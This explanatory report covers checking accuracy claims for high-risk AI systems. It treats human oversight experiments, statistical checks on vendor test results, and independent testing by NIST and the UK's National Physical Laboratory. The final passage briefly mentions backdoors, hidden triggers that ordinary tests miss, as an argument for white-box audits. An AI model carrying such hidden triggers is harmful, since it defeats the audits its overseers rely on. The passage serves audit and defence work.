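To test whether oversight catches errors, experimenters need cases where they know the system is wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time makes only about five mistakes in 100 cases, so they may have to plant more. But reviewers who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The assessor also sees the system before most deployers have chosen their staff. A provider might test reviewers who have five minutes per case, and a hospital might later give its own reviewers only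 one. Records from real use can show what happened at the hospital, but deployers collect them through monitoring after the sale.

The law sets no threshold for effective human oversight, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" on which to base one. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the draft as terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that broad seems unlikely to state what share of errors a radiologist or a recruiter must catch.

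### The accuracy of a person and a system together

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects 40 of the 100 errors, and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct answers. That leaves 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 correct answers, so the review lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

If a is the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, then:

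Accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

The pair does worse than the system alone whenever a × w is greater than (1 − a) × c. A reviewer can more easily reduce accuracy when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The next table keeps the reviewer the same (c = 40%, w = 5%) and changes only the system.

| System alone | Pair | Highest w at which the pair is no worse |
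|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 98% | 93.9% | 0.8% |

A provider that reports only the share of errors its reviewers catch leaves out how often they override correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that tests of people who work with AI have to measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Wrong overrides are common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI contradicted their first answer, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

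A reviewer can be worth keeping even if they lower accuracy. If the 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 45 wrong overrides led only to needless appointments, most patients would probably prefer to have the reviewer. The assessor needs the sensitivity and specificity of the reviewer and system together, for the same reasons as for the system alone.

Two-person confirmation might change the accuracy figures in the stadium example, where the provider claimed the right name in 94% of searches and a wrong one in 0.1%. If two employees judge independently, and each confirms 95% of the right names and 30% of the wrong ones, both would confirm the right name in about 85% of searches (94% × 0.95²) and a wrong name in about 0.009% (0.1% × 0.3²). If the second employee copies the first, the figures are about 89% and 0.03%, the same as for one employee alone. An assessor can at least check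 whether the second employee's screen shows the first one's decision.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they can reach "synergy", where person and system together outperform either alone. To demonstrate synergy, a study has to measure the performance of the person alone, the system alone and the two together.

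*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on doctors who use AI, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that compared physicians' performance on difficult diagnoses with and without the language model GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only 50 physicians and six written cases, and it did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model. Still, using GPT-4's own score to estimate how physicians performed with it would have overstated their median score in this trial by 16 percentage points.

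### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

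Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% in the other group (68.9% to 78.3%). The rest were "interval cancers", which were found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

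These results are for radiologists and software working together under one procedure. No group's mammograms were read by the software alone, so the trial does not measure the software's own accuracy or how often radiologists corrected it. A hospital that let the same software dismiss mammograms without a radiologist could not rely on the 80.5% figure.

The sensitivity figures also depend on which cancers were diagnosed. Based on the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, and others might never have harmed the patient. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

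A notified body could not realistically require a study like this before every sale. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so 106,000 participants produced only about 780 cases for calculating sensitivity. Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A provider may have replaced its software several times in those almost five years.

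### When the advice is wrong

Smaller experiments are cheaper, and researchers can plant errors in the AI's suggestions. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group was given sound suggestions, while the other's contained serious errors, in three of the six cases according to Sánchez. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helps, but it does show that an assessor should not treat a training certificate as proof that people will resist bad advice.

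Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. These results suggest that radiologists and software can make the same mistake, which corresponds to a low c in the formula for the pair. The results can't be used to predict how often patients would be harmed, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would.

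Human overseers can also miss unfair AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the developers had programmed the system for fairness, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Hiring software goes through internal control, so the law does not require an outsider to check before sale whether recruiters would notice discriminatory advice.

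### Can oversight make a flawed system look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that human oversight can do harm. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring them to do so therefore leaves the errors in place while reassuring the public, and it lets vendors and senior officials blame the employee who accepted the output. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false face recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green says that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

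Human oversight can be tested, and better design can improve it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were seriously wrong. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

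Green would accept much of this reply. The same article calls for experiments that test people and algorithms together before an agency adopts a system, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and for monitoring once the system is in use. It also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff did override many algorithmic errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposed making randomised trials of oversight part of the AI Act's conformity assessments, but Article 14 as adopted does not mention such trials.

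Cost is one reason for caution about such a requirement. Langer and colleagues point out that tests of oversight need specialists, may not carry over to another workplace, and may need repeating after software updates or staff changes. They suggest using a checklist, and adding an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear answer. The case for an experiment is strongest when a provider defends a modest accuracy figure by saying that a person checks every answer, because that defence depends on c and w, which the provider's own test of the system does not measure.

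Testing answers only part of Green's objection. Some critics oppose police face recognition no matter how accurate it is, and Green argues that better oversight would make such a system harder to challenge. An experiment can show that two employees catch most false matches, but not whether a stadium should use face recognition on its visitors at all.

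## What can be checked from the vendor's own test results?

An assessor usually starts with a test that the provider designed, ran and reported. How much of it the assessor can verify depends on the records that the provider hands over. They range from a single percentage to a repeat of the test under the assessor's eyes:

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What the assessor can do | Errors the assessor can find |
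|---|---|---|
| Summary figure | Ask for the missing details | Hardly any |
| Full test report, with case counts | Check whether the figures fit together; calculate the uncertainty | Arithmetic mistakes, impossible percentages, tests that are too small |
| Case-by-case outputs with reference labels | Recalculate every figure, overall and by group | Unusual formulas, repeated patients, missing cases, weak groups |
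| Rerun with the assessor watching | Compare the new outputs with the old ones | Invented or edited outputs, the wrong software version or threshold |

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 chest X-rays in the earlier tumour detector's test set show a tumour, and the provider advertises a sensitivity of 95%. An assessor can't tell from the percentage alone whether the detector found 190 of 200 tumours or 19 of 20. A full report gives the counts, the decision threshold and the source of the labels.

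A case-by-case file has one row for each image, with the patient's number, the hospital, the label, the detector's score and its final answer. The assessor can count the 190 correct detections and examine what the report left out, such as the sensitivity at each hospital. But the file would look the same if an engineer had typed in the scores by hand.

A rerun deals with that possibility. The assessor records the software's checksum, watches the engineers run the stored images through it, and compares the outputs with the original file. This works only for stored cases. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) notes that tests on a fixed database are repeatable, while tests of a system in everyday use generally are not. The stadium company could rerun its saved footage, but not a live trial on match day. If a product uses a language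 model that words its answers differently each time, the assessor and the provider should agree beforehand how much variation is acceptable. A rerun uses the same images and labels as the original test, so it repeats any fault in them.

### Recomputing the figures

With the case-by-case file, an assessor can recompute the provider's figures. This reveals arithmetic errors and formulas that a reader wouldn't expect. Suppose a detector found 160 of 200 tumours at a large hospital and all 10 at a small one. The average of the two hospitals' sensitivities is 90%, but the detector found only 170 of the 210 tumours, or 81%. Both calculations have their uses, but a report that gives the 90% without explaining how it was calculated will mislead most readers.

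The file also helps when a provider claims that a new version beats the old one, for example by finding 190 tumours instead of 186. The assessor can look at the images on which the two versions disagree. If the new version found 9 tumours that the old one missed, and missed 5 that the old one found, the evidence for an improvement is weak, because two equally good versions would split 14 disagreements at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. This is a form of McNemar's test, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends for comparing two systems on the same cases. An assessor who has only the totals can't run this test, because many patterns of disagreement produce the same totals.

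### Are the reported percentages possible?

Without the case-by-case file, an assessor can still test whether the reported figures could all be true. In a subgroup with 20 tumours, sensitivity can only be a multiple of 5%. If the report gives 93%, either the percentage or the number of tumours is wrong. The figures also constrain one another, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

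Accuracy = (share of positive cases × sensitivity) + (share of negative cases × specificity)

If 200 of 2,000 test images show a tumour, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% give an accuracy of 90.5%. A reported accuracy of 93% would be inconsistent with those figures. It would fit a test set in which 60% of the images show a tumour, so the provider may have copied it from a different test.

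Fazekas and Kovács (2023) automated this kind of check in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Their method looks for any combination of true positives and true negatives that would produce all the reported scores, after allowing for rounding. If none exists, the scores or the description of the test must be wrong. The method involves no statistics and so raises no false alarms, but it doesn't identify which of the two is wrong. According to *mlscorecheck* (2023), the free software that runs the check needs the scores, their rounding, and a description of the experiment that includes the case counts, all of which a provider's full report should contain.

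The method has found errors in research papers. One paper on predicting premature births used a public collection of 300 recordings, 38 of them from premature births, and reported 94.47% accuracy. The researchers had divided the recordings into five parts and tested on each in turn. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways to distribute the positive and negative cases among the parts, and none could produce the reported scores. The scores would be possible if the test had included artificial cases generated from the real ones, which is a form of leakage. Other scientists had already reached the same diagnosis, but only by rebuilding the methods of 11 papers.

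In an earlier analysis, Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 papers on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Some research teams scored every pixel, including the black border around the eye, which makes up about 30% of the image and is very easy to classify. Others left the border out. About 30% of the scores matched neither approach. They also looked at ten highly cited papers on skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail to check, and two of those had scores that didn't fit the usual definitions or the stated test.

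These were academic papers, so the results don't show how often vendors make such mistakes. Passing the check also proves little. With 1,000 or more positive cases, any sensitivity reported as a percentage to one decimal place is possible, and a provider that invents a consistent set of counts will pass.

### Sampling uncertainty

Even correct figures depend on which cases happened to be in the test. If the provider collected another 200 tumour images from the same hospitals, the detector might detect the tumour in 186 or 193 of them. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many people repeated the test with new images and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

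The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n the number of cases. It works badly for small tests and high scores. For 19 tumours out of 20 it gives 85.4% to 104.6%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. For x correct answers in n cases, the 95% Wilson interval is:

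[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

It works roughly as if the tester had added four imaginary cases, two right and two wrong, which shifts the interval away from 100%. For 190 tumours out of 200, the midpoint is 191.92 / 203.84, or 94.2%, and the margin is 1.96 × √10.46 / 203.84, or 3.1 percentage points. The table shows the interval for this test and two smaller ones.

| Tumours found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
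|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

If the provider had set a minimum sensitivity of 90%, the first result would support its claim but the second wouldn't, even though the percentages are the same. This matters most for subgroups. A provider may report 95% for both men and women when the figure for women is based on only 20 tumours.

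Sensitivity is measured only on positive cases, so its uncertainty depends on how many of them the test includes. Anglin (2026) calculates the number needed in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, using a method closely related to the Wilson interval. If the true sensitivity is 95%, testers need 314 positive cases for a margin of 2.5 percentage points. In the earlier example with 20 melanomas in every 10,000 lesions, that would mean photographing 157,000 lesions. A provider can reach 314 melanomas with far fewer lesions by deliberately collecting melanomas, but then it can't calculate the predictive values directly from the test.

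### When the test finds no errors

The stadium company says its system wrongly names somebody in 0.1% of searches for people who are not in the database. Suppose it ran 1,000 such searches and got no false matches. This test can't rule out a rate three times as high as the claim, because a system with a false-match rate of 0.3% would also produce no false matches in 1,000 searches about 5% of the time.

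The general form of this argument is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US standards agency NIST, applied it to biometric systems. To support a false-match rate of 0.1%, a company needs at least 3,000 independent searches with no errors. With one error, it needs about 4,740.

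The rule gives only an upper limit. Mansfield and Wayman suggest estimating an error rate from a test large enough to produce at least 30 errors, after which the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For a rate of 0.1%, that takes about 30,000 searches. Iyer warns against reading this as advice to keep testing until 30 errors turn up, because the size of the test would then depend on its results. A provider that stops testing when its running score looks good creates a similar problem.

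### Several images of one patient

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. A tester learns less from ten images of each of 100 people than from one image of each of 1,000, because a system that fails on someone's first image will often fail on the next. The stadium company might reach 3,000 error-free searches by photographing 300 people ten times each. If each person's ten results were always the same, the test would provide only as much evidence as 300 searches, enough to support an error rate below 1%.

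Real cases usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If every patient contributes B images, and ρ measures how alike the results for one patient are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the effective number of cases is:

Effective n = n / (1 + ρ × (B − 1))

Suppose the 200 tumour images came from 50 patients, with four images each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of images is 200 / 2.5, or 80, and the Wilson interval widens from 91.0%–97.3% to 87.8%–98.0%. The interval now extends below 90%, so the results no longer support a claimed minimum of 90%. Anglin found in simulations that testers should also correct for the small number of people, which widens the interval slightly more.

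Some measures, such as the F1 score, aren't simple proportions and have no Wilson interval. Testers can use the bootstrap instead, in which a computer draws thousands of random samples from the test cases, allowing repeats, and records how much the score varies between samples. *Performance metrics in machine learning* advises drawing all of a participant's cases together when one participant supplied several. The assessor can do this only if the case-by-case file includes participant ID numbers, which are often missing from a test report.

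### Choosing the best of many results

Confidence intervals allow for luck in the choice of cases, but they don't allow for a provider that runs many tests and reports the best one. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and score them all on the same 500 cases. Each score will typically differ from 90% by about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 times that far above the true value:

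90% + 1.87 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 92.5%

The provider sells the version that scored 92.5%, but its customers get 90% accuracy. When a provider picks the best-scoring version this way, that version's entire Wilson interval would lie above 90% about 30% of the time. The bias is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best version would score about 91.8%.

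Choosing the best of many results can even make guessing look like skill. If 1,000 programs each flip a coin for 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will get about 66 right. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) argues that researchers neglect this effect in public competitions, where the winning team is both good and lucky. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction for this bias that adapts to its strength.

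Choosing the decision threshold, or cutoff, after the test has a similar effect. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for a depression questionnaire. The researchers pooled data on 44,503 people, drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes, and chose the best-performing cutoff in each sample. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people per sample and 1.8 points with 1,000. Fixing the cutoff beforehand removed the bias. The questionnaire doesn't use AI, but a tumour detector's threshold works the same way.

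Dropped cases can matter more than either. Many systems return "no result" for some images. If the detector gives no result for 20 of the 200 tumour images and finds the tumour in 171 of the other 180, the provider can report a sensitivity of 95%, although the figure over all 200 is 85.5%. Leaving these images out can be fair, as with the blurred X-rays in the earlier example, if a radiologist reads them and the report states how many there were.

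A provider could also repeat the whole test until its system passes. A detector with a true sensitivity of 93% has about a 17% chance of finding at least 190 of 200 tumours in one test. Over five tests, each with new images, its chance of doing so at least once is about 60%. Someone who saw only the successful report could not tell whether the detector had passed on the first attempt.

### Protocols, logs and single-use test sets

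The best protection is a protocol that the provider writes before the test and gives to the assessor at that point, so that nobody can backdate it. It should fix:

- the software version, with its checksum
- the decision threshold and the lowest acceptable result
- which cases count, and how to score a "no result"
- the number of cases and the point at which the test ends
- the formulas, including how to combine hospitals and how to treat several images of one patient

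The AI Act requires providers to define their metrics and thresholds in advance, but it doesn't require them to deposit a protocol with anyone. A provider may have good reasons to depart from its protocol, for instance if a hospital sends corrupted files. It can then report the results with and without the change.

A complete log of runs lets an assessor see how many versions the vendor tested. The assessor can also correct for the bias from choosing the version with the best score, but only if the log includes every version's answer to every case and not just the final scores. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) describes how to calculate a lower limit for the chosen version's true performance from all the versions' answers and the correct labels.

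The third safeguard is to use the test set only once. The engineers use separate validation data to choose among versions, then run the chosen version on the test set and report the result, good or bad. If they use that result to improve the program and then test it again on the same images, those images have become part of its development. A provider whose product fails therefore needs new test cases. These are expensive for rare conditions, so providers are strongly tempted to reuse the old ones.

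If the log is missing, an assessor can still estimate how much hidden selection would explain a result. Testing about 20 versions with a true accuracy of 90% and reporting only the best would be enough to explain a score of 92.5% on 500 cases, and a company could produce that many versions in an afternoon. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) develops such a method for public rankings of language models. Its results depend on assumptions that an outsider can't verify about how closely the hidden versions resemble the winner.

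### How fully do providers report their tests?

Providers have not yet had to file technical documentation under the Act, so the closest evidence comes from medical devices in the United States. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023.

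| Item | Share of summaries that reported it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Demographic characteristics of participants | 4.5% |

Most of these summaries are less detailed than a full report. Among those with an available sample size, the median was 300. If 100 of those 300 people had the condition and the device found 95 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity would run from 88.8% to 97.8%, even before the results were broken down by group. Reporting has improved in some respects. The share of summaries that assessed demographic bias rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones.

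The study covers only what the public can read. FDA reviewers may have seen much more, and a notified body will also see much more. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which gives manufacturers less reason to publish a full accuracy study. Still, a hospital checking a vendor's claim before buying often has only the public summary and whatever the vendor agrees to send.

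Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, and 12 had posted results. They relied on trial numbers in FDA documents, so they may have missed some trials. Registration helps an assessor detect selection effects because it creates a public record of a trial before anyone knows the outcome. An assessor can ask what happened to the 22 trials without posted results, although some may simply be unfinished. The search found no trials to ask about for the other 1,323 devices.

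Academic papers have gaps in the same places. According to *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers evaluate clinical AI, papers on diagnostic systems often omit how the authors chose the threshold, how they handled missing data, and how uncertain the results are. Vendors disclose even less when they don't have to. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* examined vendors of veterinary AI, which the Act does not class as high-risk. It found that 36.8% of imaging software vendors cited peer-reviewed evidence and reported specific accuracy measures, compared with 2.1% of vendors of generative AI and note-taking tools.

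### What the records cannot reveal

An assessor can look for traces of undisclosed tests, such as gaps in the numbering of runs or a contract with a hospital whose images appear in no report. But an engineer who tried the detector on a separate computer and deleted the results may have left no trace. A protocol helps only from the day the provider hands it over, and by then the provider may already know which hospital's images suit its product.

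The choice of test population is even harder to judge from records, because a provider can choose easy cases and document them perfectly. Suppose a test set contains mostly large tumours, which the detector finds more easily than small ones. If the file records each tumour's size, the assessor can adjust the accuracy figure, as with the stadium's daylight and floodlit matches. Otherwise, the counts will be correct and the rerun will match, but the figure will still be too high for a hospital that sees many small tumours.

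Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't show how accurate the detector would be on a different mix of tumours. Mansfield and Wayman point out that as a test grows, errors due to its setting and choice of volunteers eventually exceed those due to its size. If the detector found 95.2% of 20,000 tumours in the same mix, the Wilson interval would be only 94.9%–95.5%, but that estimate would still be for a hospital that sees mostly large tumours.

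## What does testing by someone other than the vendor add?

A provider's records may not reveal that it picked easy cases, but an outside tester can collect different ones. If the tumour detector's provider tested it mostly on large tumours, an assessor could run it on the next 2,000 X-rays from a hospital that has never worked with the provider. The provider then doesn't choose the cases, and can't repeat the test in private until the detector passes.

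### How an independent test works

The order of the steps matters as much as who carries them out:

1. The provider hands over a finished version of the system, and the assessor records its checksum.
2. Both sides sign a test protocol, including the result that counts as a failure.
3. The assessor collects cases that nobody at the provider has seen. Experts label them without seeing the system's answers.
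4. The assessor runs the system on every case and reports the result, good or bad.

This order keeps the provider's engineers from adjusting the system to the test cases.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to use valid methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that would let someone repeat the test, and protect its impartiality. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test that the accreditation body has checked, so accreditation for blood tests does not cover face recognition. The standard also does not specify which faces or tumours a test should include, so an accredited laboratory could carefully measure accuracy on the wrong population.

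### How many fresh cases are enough?

Suppose a vendor claims 95% sensitivity and the truth is 90%. The assessor tests the system on n fresh positive cases and rejects the claim if it misses c or more. To be fair to the vendor, the assessor picks the lowest c at which a system that really achieves 95% would fail no more than 5% of the time. If q is the true miss rate, the chance of rejecting the claim is:

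P(at least c misses) = Σ C(n, m) × q^m × (1 − q)^(n − m), summed from m = c to n

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m cases out of n. Setting q to 5% gives the risk of rejecting a true claim. Setting it to 10% gives the power of the test, which is the chance of rejecting this false claim.

| Fresh positive cases | Misses needed to reject the claim | Risk of rejecting a true 95% | Chance of exposing a true 90% |
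|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 54.9% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 85.7% |

With 50 cases, the assessor would probably not detect the exaggeration. Even if the system found 45 of the 50, exactly 90%, the assessor could not reject the claim. An assessor who reports "no evidence against the vendor's figure" should therefore say how likely the test was to find such evidence.

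The assessor can also require the vendor to show that sensitivity is above 90%. To pass a test with 200 cases, the system may miss no more than 12. A system with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 80% of the time, and one at 90% only about 3% of the time. With 50 cases, the system may miss only one, and the 95% system would pass 28% of the time. So a small test is unfair either to the buyer or to an honest vendor, depending on which rule the assessor chooses.

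### Face recognition tests at NIST

The US standards agency NIST runs the best-known independent tests of biometric software. Developers may submit a face recognition algorithm whenever they are ready, and NIST runs it on very large sets of images that developers can't practise on. NIST describes its datasets for a similar test of iris recognition as "sequestered". To study demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, far more than a single vendor's assessor could collect.

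The programme has separate tests for one-to-one verification (is this the person in the passport?) and one-to-many identification (who in the database is this?). The AI Act's high-risk category leaves out verification, so only the identification tests would help to assess the stadium system. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top performance in NIST's latest identification benchmark. Much of the other news from 2026 concerns verification. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's algorithm rose from 289th to 178th place at matching visa photographs with border photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the leaders barely changed between January and March, apart from a strong new entry from ROC.

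Rankings are a poor basis for judging an accuracy claim, because 100 places may separate two nearly equal error rates. Error rates are more useful if the test conditions are reported with them. In a result NIST dates to 22 October 2026, fingerprint software from Bio Web Solutions missed 0.018% of true matches when using two fingers with a false-match limit of 1%. With one finger and a limit of 0.01%, it missed 0.49%, about 27 times as many. For faces, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the error rate in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, and warns that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images.

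NIST sets no pass mark for face recognition, so a vendor whose product came last could still truthfully advertise that NIST had tested it. NIST (2018) also states that naming a product in a report does not imply that NIST endorses it or that it is the best available for the purpose.

### What a test of British police software found

In December 2025 the British government published an independent test of the face recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database. The UK is outside the AI Act, but the test is a good model for the stadium system. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test and describes the method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and mixed their reference photographs with about 180,000 custody images, with equal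 numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. A vendor could have advertised that figure truthfully. But without a threshold the software always suggests somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The laboratory therefore also measured both kinds of error at several thresholds, for each group:

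| People in the search photographs | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

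At a match threshold of 0.8, a search with a Black woman's photograph was about 25 times as likely to produce a false match as one with a Black man's. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software failed to find 17% of the Black men. Neither problem shows in the overall figures. The laboratory points out that a false match mostly affects the person in the database, whom police may now treat as a suspect, rather than the person whose photograph was searched.

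The laboratory also counted a search as having found nobody when the software could not process the photograph, so difficult images stayed in the results.

Even this test was small for some groups. The 9.9% comes from 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. The zeros at 0.9 also don't prove that false matches never happen. If each woman's searches always gave the same result, the true rate for this group could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

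The searches were also easier than many real ones. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras, and the real database is much larger, with more than 19 million custody photographs. At a threshold of 0.85, the software produced false matches in 0.2% of searches. If comparisons were independent, it would produce them in roughly 19% of searches of a database that size (1 − 0.998^106). This is only a rough projection, since the real database has a different mix of people, but it shows why police could not assume a 0.2% rate for their own searches.

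The results apply only to the version tested. The laboratory tested version 5.5 because the police were using it, though it dated from 2020 and the vendor, Cognitec, had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police could have learned little about their own version from a NIST result for a newer one.

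A good test does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

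### Queries, scores and full access

The police software gave the laboratory a similarity score for each match. Had it returned only names at a threshold of 0.9, the laboratory would have seen no false matches in any group. How much an assessor can find depends partly on this kind of access:

| Access | What the assessor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Count errors on fresh cases at the provider's threshold | Errors at other thresholds; whether the provider altered the answers |
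| Outputs with scores (a form of "grey-box") | Calculate errors at any threshold; check calibration | Why the system fails |
| Full access to the model ("white-box") | Search systematically for inputs that make it fail; study its internal workings | How often such inputs occur in real use |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. No tester can try every possible input, so queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Ordinary test sets easily miss rare failures and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a system's behaviour). With full access, a tester can calculate which small changes to an image would most disturb the system, instead of guessing. The paper also calls for assessors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and the developer's own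 test results.

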